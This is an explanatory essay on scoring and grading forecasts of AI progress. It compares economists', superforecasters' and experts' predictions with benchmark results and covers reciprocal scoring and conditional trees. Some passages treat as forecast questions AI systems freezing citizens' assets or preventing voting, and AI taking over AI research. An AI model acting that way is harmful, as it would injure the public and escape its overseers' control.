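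Neither score accounts for the order of the outcomes. If AI progress turns out to be rapid, a forecaster who expected moderate progress was closer than one who expected slow progress. The ranked probability score reflects this by adding up the squared errors on cumulative questions. With three scenarios, it adds the Brier scores for two yes-or-no questions, "Will progress be slow?" and "Will progress be slow or moderate?" Forecasters get the best expected score on each question by reporting their true beliefs, so doing this also gives them the best expected total. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) notes that the ranked probability score penalizes probability more heavily when it is placed far from the true category.

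These rules reward honesty only if forecasters try to maximize their expected score. A prize for first place alone encourages exaggeration. When fifty forecasters give rapid progress a 14% chance and one other gives it 90%, the one who said 90% will win outright if it happens, whatever they really believe.

### Scoring two forecasts of 2030

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave slow, moderate and rapid progress average weights of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. Bayesian Investor, the dissenting superforecaster, gave 3%, 48% and 49%. If progress turns out to be rapid, the economists' Brier score will be

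0.386² + 0.474² + (1 − 0.140)² = 0.149 + 0.225 + 0.740 = 1.11

The other scores follow in the same way:

| Score | Forecast | If slow | If moderate | If rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Economists | 0.62 | 0.45 | 1.11 |
| Brier | Bayesian Investor | 1.41 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Logarithmic | Economists | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.97 |
| Logarithmic | Bayesian Investor | 3.51 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Ranked probability | Economists | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
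| Ranked probability | Bayesian Investor | 1.18 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

A person who knew nothing and gave each scenario a probability of one third would get a Brier score of 0.67 and a logarithmic score of 1.10 whichever scenario occurred. The economists would do worse than this only if progress were rapid, and Bayesian Investor only if it were slow.

If progress is moderate, the winner depends on the scoring rule. Bayesian Investor does slightly better on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the 48% he gave to the true outcome. The economists do better on the Brier score, because they divided the rest of their probability between two wrong outcomes while he put nearly all of his on one. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) found no clear criterion for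 choosing among them. Among forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. Whoever runs a comparison should choose the rule before the outcome is known, so that they can't pick the one that favors a particular forecaster.

The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters most for unlikely disasters. Suppose a catastrophe has a true chance of 1%, and two people forecast 0.01% and 1.99%. Both are wrong by 0.99 percentage points, so their expected Brier scores are equal. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for the error is about twelve times as large for the 0.01% forecast. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021), which examines a similar case, suggests that the Brier score may suit situations where overconfidence is less dangerous.

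### What one outcome can show

Each side expects its own forecast to get the lower, and therefore better, Brier score. Under the economists' probabilities, the expected score is 0.61 for their forecast and 0.86 for Bayesian Investor's. Under Bayesian Investor's probabilities, it is 0.53 for his forecast and 0.78 for theirs.

The outcome will be some evidence about whose probabilities were better. He gave rapid progress 3.5 times the probability that the economists did. If it happens, an observer who had considered only these two forecasts, and thought them equally likely to be right, should be 78% confident that his forecast was better than the economists'. The economists gave slow progress nearly 13 times the probability that he did, so if progress is slow, the same observer should be 93% confident that their forecast was better. Moderate progress would be almost no evidence either way,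 because both forecasts gave it nearly the same probability. That probability was a little under 50%, so the result in 2030 may well do little to settle the dispute.

Even a clear result would not prove that the losing forecast was unreasonable, because events with a 14% chance happen about one time in seven. It also would not show that the winner's reasoning was sound, since progress could be rapid for reasons he never considered.

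How these two forecasts came to be compared also matters. Bayesian Investor reports that he gave rapid progress a higher probability than any other superforecaster in the survey. Every large group has someone at the extreme, who will look perceptive if the extreme outcome happens. Doing well on questions chosen without regard to his answers would be stronger evidence of skill.

The economists have a different advantage, because their forecast is an average. Suppose two people give rapid progress probabilities of 0% and 28%. If it happens, their scores on the yes-or-no question are 1 and 0.52, which average 0.76, while their averaged forecast of 14% scores slightly better, at 0.74. If it doesn't happen, the averaged forecast again scores slightly better than the average of their two scores. A group's average forecast can therefore score better than a typical member's without anyone having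 special insight.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 20% of the events they give a 20% chance will occur. A single event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because it either happens or doesn't.

Even fifty events give only a rough test of calibration. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 20% to each of fifty unrelated events, ten should happen on average, but anything from about five to fifteen (10% to 30%) would be unremarkable. With a thousand events, the usual range narrows to roughly 175 to 225 (17.5% to 22.5%).

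Large tests of this kind are possible where results arrive regularly. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) compared language models' forecasts with 3,068 estimated effects from economics experiments and found that the models' ranges contained the results about as often as they should. But the effects came from only 39 papers, so the test had far fewer than 3,068 independent results. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI research agents to write 1,499 varied forecasting questions and resolve them several months later. Earlier efforts to automate this work had relied on recurring data such as weather and stock prices.

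Adding more questions helps less when one cause affects all the answers. If AI advances faster than expected, forecasts of programming ability, revenue, adoption and energy use may all be too low. If someone answers 100 questions on AI and the correlation between any two outcomes is 0.2, the share of events that happen is about as uncertain as it would be with five independent questions.

A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being skilled. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days can say 30% every morning and be perfectly calibrated. A more skilled forecaster gives high probabilities of rain on wet days and low ones on dry days, and the Brier and logarithmic scores reward this.

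### Scoring a range of growth rates

Forecasts of growth usually come as percentiles. The quantile score, also called pinball loss, is a common way to score them. For a 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.1 for each percentage point by which growth falls below the stated number, and 0.9 for each point by which growth exceeds it. Raising the stated number by one point therefore adds 0.1 to the penalty if growth turns out lower and subtracts 0.9 if growth turns out higher. These changes balance on average when the chance of higher growth is 10%, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the 90th percentile they actually believe. The weights are reversed for a 10th percentile and are both 0.5 for a median.

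For annual growth in the late 2040s after rapid AI progress, the economists' 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile were 1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0%. The AI experts' were 2.3%, 5.3% and 9.3%. If growth turns out to be 8%, the economists' total penalty is

0.1 × (8 − 1) + 0.5 × (8 − 3.5) + 0.9 × (8 − 7) = 3.85

The AI experts' penalty would be only 2.05. If growth is 3%, the economists would have the lower penalty, 0.85 against 1.85.

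Scoring a forecast by adding up the squared distances between the result and each percentile would reward false confidence, because a forecaster would do best by giving their mean forecast for every percentile, with no range.

Three percentiles give little information about what a forecaster expects in extreme cases. The continuous ranked probability score uses the whole distribution. For every possible growth rate, it computes the yes-or-no Brier score of the forecast probability that growth will be no higher than that rate, then integrates these scores over all rates. If a forecaster is certain of a single number, the score is the distance between that number and the outcome.

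A fair comparison also requires two forecasts to cover the same period. Bayesian Investor's median of 32% was for growth from 2030 to 2050, while the main survey asked about the late 2040s. He writes that his forecast for the later years should have been higher, because he thinks growth is more likely to speed up than slow down.

### Conditional forecasts

The growth forecasts in the example above assume rapid progress, so nobody can score them if progress is slow or moderate. The economists' own weights imply an 86% chance of that. Forecasters who expect their forecast to go unscored have little reason to work hard on it, even if the scoring rule is proper.

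Conditional forecasts, including those that assume slow or rapid AI progress, are also easy to mistake for claims about cause and effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two questions about COVID-19 deaths, one assuming a mask mandate and the other assuming none. A forecaster may believe that masks save lives and still predict more deaths with a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying.

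The paper's remedy is to ask what would happen if a government introduced the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same at first. This question is about the policy's causal effect, which is the difference between what happens with the policy and without it. At most one of these situations can occur, so later events can't reveal the true difference.

### Deciding what happened

Before applying a scoring rule, someone has to decide which outcome occurred. This is difficult for the three scenarios because each combines many abilities. By 2030, AI may match the rapid scenario in software and the slow one in housework. Karger and colleagues told respondents to choose the best match on balance, but two careful judges could weigh the parts differently.

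Separate questions about each ability would be easier to resolve, but they can't simply replace the scenario, because the probability of each part doesn't determine the probability of the whole. For example, when five abilities each have a 50% chance of reaching the rapid level, the chance that all five reach it is about 3% if they are independent and 50% if they always advance together.

LEAP plans to have its panel vote on which scenario occurred, so forecasts could be scored against either the winning scenario or the vote shares. Suppose 20% of the panel votes for slow progress, 50% for moderate and 30% for rapid. If the largest share decides the outcome, moderate progress has occurred, and the economists score better than Bayesian Investor, with 0.45 against 0.51 (lower is better). If forecasters are predicting the shares themselves, the squared errors are about 0.06 and 0.07, and both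 did well. Panelists who are also forecasters may be inclined to vote for whatever they predicted, which a separate group of judges would avoid. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" for questions that have no other source for an answer, though forecasters would then have to predict the council's standards as well as future events.

A measurable quantity can also stand for a broader change. In its pilot survey, METR (2025) used unprecedented changes in global energy use as signs of extreme growth or instability. Energy use is easier to measure than "transformation", but AI could transform politics or office work without causing an unprecedented change in energy use.

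Forecasts of AI's contribution to the economy are the hardest to resolve. Karger and colleagues cite a projection that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Statisticians will publish GDP for that year, but nobody can observe what it would have been without AI. Even if economists estimate GDP without AI to within 1.5%, a true gain of 1.5% could appear to be anything from zero to about 3%.

Comparing workers or firms that AI affects more with those it affects less can help but doesn't remove the problem. One American study that Karger and colleagues describe found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found similar falls but no strong link to whether firms had adopted AI. A question about whether AI had reduced young people's employment could therefore resolve differently depending on which evidence its rules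 accept.

### Updating on early signs

Forecasters can learn from early signs before 2030. Using Bayes' rule, they update the weight on each scenario by multiplying it by the probability of seeing the sign in that scenario, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 100%.

Imagine a sign that might appear by the end of 2027, such as AI completing software projects that take a person several weeks. Suppose its probability is 0.05 if the world is heading for slow progress, 0.2 for moderate and 0.6 for rapid. These numbers are invented. If the sign appears, the economists' weights change as follows:

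| Scenario | Old weight | Chance of the sign | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 0.05 | 0.0193 | 10% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 0.2 | 0.0948 | 48% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 0.6 | 0.0840 | 42% |

The weight on rapid progress triples, while the weight on moderate progress hardly changes because the sign is about as likely in that scenario as it is overall. If the sign hasn't appeared by the end of 2027, the weights become about 46%, 47% and 7%. Its absence is weaker evidence than its presence because the economists already thought it unlikely to appear.

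The products in the table add up to 0.198, so the economists' weights imply a 20% chance of seeing the sign. With the same assumptions, Bayesian Investor's weights imply 39%. Researchers could score both numbers at the end of 2027 and get some evidence years before the scenarios resolve.

The result is only as reliable as the probabilities in the third column. People who disagree about AI will often disagree about those too. After the event, forecasters may also be tempted to decide that a surprising sign was never important, which they can guard against by writing the probabilities down in advance. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that government planning include concrete triggers for revising the assumption that AGI is far away. Their examples are AI that can complete multi-week software projects on its own, and AI systems that substantially automate more than half of AI research.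 The first is much easier to check than the second.

Forecasters can also err by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a second benchmark shows almost the same thing as the first. A forecaster who treats it as independent and applies the same probabilities again will raise the probability of rapid progress from 42% to 72%, despite having learned hardly anything new.

### Choosing which signs to watch

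A useful sign must be reasonably likely to appear and must change people's minds if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method called conditional trees to find such signs. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested it on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defining extinction as the population falling below 5,000.

They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability of extinction and then named events, usually at three successive dates, that would change it substantially. They had to consider each event at least 10% likely. Staff turned the suggestions into 75 questions with detailed resolution rules, and adjusted the thresholds so the answers would not be nearly certain in advance.

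Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the events were and how each answer would change their forecast of extinction. The researchers used these estimates to calculate the value of information, which measures how much a person expects to learn from an answer. This value is low for an event that would be shocking but almost certainly won't happen. The invented sign above would reduce the economists' expected Brier score from 0.607 to 0.566 on average, or by about 7%. McCaslin and colleagues also report their results as the share of uncertainty that an answer would remove.

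The questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). The best question overall, about AI causing many deaths and the response being ineffectual, would remove 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. One of the stronger questions for 2030 was whether AI systems in some country would, for example, freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or prevent at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election.

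Eight people are too few to establish a ninefold difference precisely. The method also measures what people think would change their minds, which may not be what predicts the outcome. The experts' most informative question was whether an AGI that met several tests of safe behaviour would exist by 2070. They put the question's value at 14.7%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.37%. Evidence that would change one group's forecasts a lot may therefore barely change the other's.

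The superforecasters often struggled to give consistent answers. Suppose someone puts extinction at 1%, a warning event at 20%, and extinction after that event at 10%. The chance of the event followed by extinction is then 2%, which is impossible if the total chance of extinction is 1%. McCaslin and colleagues add that there is little evidence on whether people can accurately make conditional forecasts or forecasts decades ahead. The method is also expensive because it takes many interviews and a team of question writers.

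Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has opened four of the most informative questions to the public, each paired with the extinction question. Once the 2030 questions resolve, researchers can at least check whether forecasters revise their views as much as they said they would.

### Rewarding forecasts before the answer is known

Even with good indicators, organisers need a way to reward forecasts about 2050 or 2100 before those years arrive. Reciprocal scoring does this by asking forecasters to predict each other's answers. The organiser divides forecasters with strong records into two separate teams and pays each person according to how close their answer is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the truth.

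However, forecasters can coordinate in other ways. In an example from the paper that proposed the method, three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they receive a prize only if their answers match. They could all do careful research and say 500 million, but they could also all say zero without doing any work, and nobody would gain by answering differently. If the others know that at least one participant always does the research, they can no longer expect to win by saying zero.

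The researchers tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that would resolve at the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first could win prizes for accuracy, the second for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (the reciprocal group), and the third by lottery. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The first two were statistically indistinguishable, and both did significantly better than the third.

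The reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (p = 0.03) on a secondary measure that used all five percentiles of each forecast. That measure added up the squared distances between the percentiles and the result, the flawed approach described above, so it is weak evidence of which group gave better ranges. A larger limitation is that the questions were about familiar quantities less than a month away. People can look up recent oil prices and expect others to do the same, but they have no such common starting point for the economy after human-level AI.

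The method can also discourage people from revealing what only they know. Its designers reply that a large team will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. They also suggest keeping team members anonymous to prevent collusion and having judges assess written explanations to discourage laziness.

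Those measures do little about an honest disagreement over how the world works. Bayesian Investor had read the same survey as everyone else and expected growth of 32% a year, while the median superforecaster expected 2.5%. Under reciprocal scoring he would do best to answer about 2.5%, whatever he believed, so the method would reward him for hiding his own forecast even if it were correct.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless propose extending such methods to long-range scenarios and to judgements of which questions and explanations are most useful. They would also use ordinary accuracy scores, which can show whether the forecasters in the reference group can be trusted, at least on questions that resolve soon.

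## How forecasts of AI capability have turned out

The earliest large test of how well people foresaw recent AI progress was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast developments in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, with incentives for both accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

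### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred. Three are scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. MATH contains competition problems for school students, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

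| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI did better than both groups expected on all four questions, and the superforecasters were further off each time. The low probabilities alone would not necessarily show a mistake, because someone who spreads their forecast over many possible scores can give each only a small probability.

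On each question, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, the experts' probabilities would make the combination about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' would. But the same improvements in language models probably contributed to all four, so the evidence for the experts is much weaker than 65 to 1.

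Some of the experts' advantage over the superforecasters on AI may come from a general tendency to expect a lot of their own field. Experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters on climate technology, where this made their forecasts less accurate. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

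Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about the 3rd percentile.

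Individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on both. But predicting no change would have worked poorly for the AI benchmarks.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a typical participant to around the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. Taking a median cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that most people share, such as expecting AI to improve too slowly.

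The institute also found that the most accurate participants did not hold distinctive views about catastrophe by 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither people who are worried about AI nor people who are not can therefore claim that this tournament's best forecasters agree with them. However, only some of the resolved questions were about AI, so a participant's overall score is a rough guide to how well they understood it.

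Murphy and colleagues looked for a similar link in LEAP, using members of the public whose accuracy they knew from other studies. The correlations were weak, between −0.20 and 0.27, and their direction depended on the subject. More accurate forecasters tended to expect less from AI in drug discovery and mathematics but to predict more investment in AI.

### LEAP's forecasts and the results so far

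LEAP's panelists began forecasting in the summer of 2025, with three more years of AI progress to learn from. The next table compares the median expert's forecasts with the best results reported so far.

| Measure and date | Median expert's forecast | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
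| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | 33% | At least 33% |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

FrontierMath consists of hundreds of mostly unpublished mathematics problems written by specialists. LEAP asked about Tiers 1 to 3, which range from olympiad and advanced undergraduate problems to ones that require an expert in the relevant branch of mathematics. Scores on the harder Tier 4 don't count towards these forecasts.

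The result for the end of 2025 was a fairly mild surprise. The median expert's 75th percentile was 41.3%, so 40.7% was just inside the range they considered most likely. The public's median forecast was lower, at 27%. The 94% figure is above the median expert's 75th percentile for 2030, which was 93%. It comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a comparison by Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and is a LEAP panelist.

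The two scores probably come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the benchmark's developer released a new version on 12 June 2026, which addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tiers 1 to 3, the developer corrected 123 problems and removed another five, leaving 295 of the original 300. Todd does not say which version the 94% refers to, but a September score is probably from the corrected one.

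Errors in the original test may have limited the highest possible score, which affects how the forecasts should be scored. If every faulty problem had a wrong answer in the key, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 57%, barely above the experts' forecast for 2027. The real limit was probably higher, because a problem can contain an error and still have the right answer in the key. Under LEAP's rules, a change to the benchmark requires a new evaluation on the original problems or, failing that, a decision made with help from outside experts. The official result could therefore be well below 94%.

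Another complication is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. LEAP's rules allow the institute to adjust or reject a score if there is evidence that training on the test substantially raised it.

The optimistic panelists' reasoning has proved a better guide to FrontierMath than the pessimists'. Optimists pointed to earlier benchmarks that AI had mastered within a few years, and to the ease of checking mathematical answers automatically, which helps in training. Pessimists expected a shortage of good mathematical data or thought that the fastest progress was over. One mathematician doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics, arguing that it takes a creativity that linguistic patterns can't supply. A high score on problems with known answers doesn't settle whether models have that creativity.

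In late 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best AI score on the hardest level of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast.

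That result is imprecise. The benchmark's problems change over time, and GPT-5.2's score was on the set for the third quarter of 2025. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that this set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the experts' 14% amounts to about two problems. The reader added that four earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more than all of them combined. Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight problems out of 15, but he does not say which set he used.

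METR's 80% time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. When LEAP asked forecasters about it on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. Superforecasters expected it to reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year, experts expected slightly less, and the public expected 3 hours. METR reported a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, so most of the increase the panel expected for the whole year had happened in less than three weeks.

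LEAP also asked when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings. The horizon would reach eight hours around the end of October 2026 if it doubled every four months, and by early 2027 if it doubled every seven.

Outsiders may not learn promptly whether a forecast has come true. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may take some time to test a new model or may not test it at all. The current version of its measurements also uses a larger set of tasks, so older and newer time horizons are not always directly comparable.

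In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to reading too much into the measure, noting that METR's best-known chart requires success only half of the time and covers only software tasks. LEAP's choice of an 80% success rate partly addresses the concern about reliability, but the measure is still limited to software. A forecaster whose estimate of the time horizon was too low may therefore have been right about AI's ability in other work.

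### Open problems in mathematics

Forecasts of AI solving open problems in mathematics appear to have missed by far more. According to Todd, AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians have solved one. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to another, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

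Mathematicians have not yet validated the Navier–Stokes proof, and Todd expects validation could take several years. He also writes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, but the *Economist* article he cites attributes that claim to OpenAI. Even if the proof fails, the survey's forecast about problems of that difficulty could still prove accurate.

If the proof is correct, the researchers were badly wrong, though not quite as wrong as the 28-year gap suggests, because a median date of 2054 leaves some probability for earlier years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains how AI Impacts' surveys arrive at such dates. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. A fair score would use the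 combined curve's probability of success by 2026, which would be low but not zero.

LEAP's experts expected a breakthrough sooner than AI Impacts' respondents did. In mid-2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. Some of the difference comes from the wording, because substantially assisting is easier than solving. The experts disagreed strongly, with a quarter giving more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

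Todd put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. He says he had expected a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new insights. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer asked the superforecaster whether the Millennium question was harder than others because it had so little history to go on. He said it had not felt harder, but that only people's accuracy would show whether it was.

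### A survey that came close

People who already expected very fast progress did better on benchmarks. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited its followers to forecast the year ahead, and 421 people answered. They were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

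| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

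AI Digest's respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, whereas LEAP's experts, who made their forecast several months later, predicted 31%. The existing scores each group was shown may partly explain the difference. AI Digest eventually told its respondents that OpenAI's o3 had scored 24%, while LEAP's panelists saw 19%, the best result Epoch AI had reported.

Some forecasters were far too optimistic about the same number. In early 2025, the median forecast from 15 people on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%, with a 25% chance of a score above 78%. A later Metaculus estimate, from 22 people, was 42.4%. In the summer of 2025, a small play-money market, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, gave a 41% chance that AI would first reach 80% in 2026, well above the chance it gave any other year. Todd's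 94% figure suggests that 2026 was correct, at least on the corrected problems.

The AI Digest survey's forecast for RE-Bench was also close to the result, but that result comes from only one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks other leading models might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was too low.

Respondents' forecasts were less accurate on questions about danger. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its assessment of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium in 2025, and a 65% chance that it would do the same for the risk from their ability to act autonomously. They gave a 30% chance that it would raise the risk from biological, chemical and similar weapons from medium to high that year, and many had doubted that AI could give novices meaningful help with such weapons. All three increases happened. The average Brier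 score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but were about as accurate, and those who expected it later were very slightly more accurate. People with similar forecasts of next year's benchmark results can still disagree about how much those results matter.

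### Grading "AI 2027"

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a much bolder forecast. It describes, step by step, how AI might take over AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. The project's members grade it by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the story. At a pace of 80%, progress that takes ten months in the story takes twelve and a half in reality. Todd cites a 2026 update in which they put the overall pace at 70% to 90%.

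One prediction shows how such a grade works. In the scenario, AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified by late summer 2025. According to a comment in *tdko's shortform*, a forum thread, the best score was about 64% when the scenario came out and 75% shortly before the deadline. By the end of the year it was 80.9%. AI had still not reached 85% after nine months, and the scenario had allowed about five, so progress on this measure was less than about 56% as fast as predicted. Some other measures, including the leading company's revenue, rose faster than in the scenario.

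An overall pace is an average of such figures, so it depends on which predictions the graders include and how much weight they give each one. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, would give most weight to the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He writes that, by OpenAI's internal measurements, this length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* predicted. A grade based mainly on this measure would be much lower than 70%.

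If the pace stayed between 70% and 90%, events that the story places at the end of 2027 would happen between about April 2028 and March 2029. But in the story, AI speeds up its own development, so most of the progress comes late. If that feedback is weaker than the authors assumed, the pace will fall just as the story accelerates, so accuracy in the early chapters is only modest evidence about the later ones.

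A pace below 100% also doesn't show that the authors' probabilities were wrong. Todd points out that the scenario described what they thought most likely, which was earlier than their median. The two differ whenever a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose someone gives an event these chances:

| 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 15% | 9% | 8% | 43% |

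The most likely single year for the event is 2027, but its cumulative probability does not pass 50% until 2030. Someone with this forecast could sincerely write a story set in 2027 while believing there is a 75% chance that the event will come later.

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. A revision in May 2025, a month after publication, lowered the probability that this would happen by 2027 but still described it as substantial. According to Epoch AI, Eli Lifland, a co-author, at one point had a median date of around 2031 for AGI. Readers who took the dates in the AI 2027 story as median forecasts would have overestimated how confident its writers were of rapid change.

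A proper score would use those probabilities, since the pace doesn't reflect how confident the authors were. Someone who considered the story certain and someone who gave it a 5% chance would both get the same grade of 80%.

Self-grading makes the result less credible, even if the graders are honest. They decide after the fact which predictions are clear enough to count and how to interpret the vague ones, and they have a reputation and a theory of AI to defend. Todd called the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, but he relied partly on the self-graded figure, so his praise is not independent confirmation. Outsiders can check individual predictions, such as the one about SWE-bench, but a trustworthy overall grade would need judges with no stake in the result and weights fixed in advance.

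### Todd's claim that almost everyone was too slow

Todd argues that almost everyone, including himself, underestimated AI progress between the spring of 2025 and October 2026. He says superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He published rough expectations for 2026 in March 2025, and he judges about three of them to be on track and three or four to be too low. Three of his formal LEAP forecasts had results within his stated ranges, by his count, and two were too low.

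Todd attributes his mistakes to uncertainty. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he did not know whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its capability index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Todd's compromise was reasonable at the time, but the faster trend continued.

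He had also thought about benchmark scores the wrong way. Under steady progress, he writes, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. One way to allow for this is to convert scores into odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On FrontierMath, the odds rose from 0.23 in April 2025 (19%) to 0.69 in December (40.7%), almost tripling in eight and a half months. If they had tripled again by mid-September 2026, the score would have been about 67%. The actual score was 94%, so even this method would have given too low a forecast, unless the corrected problems account for the difference.

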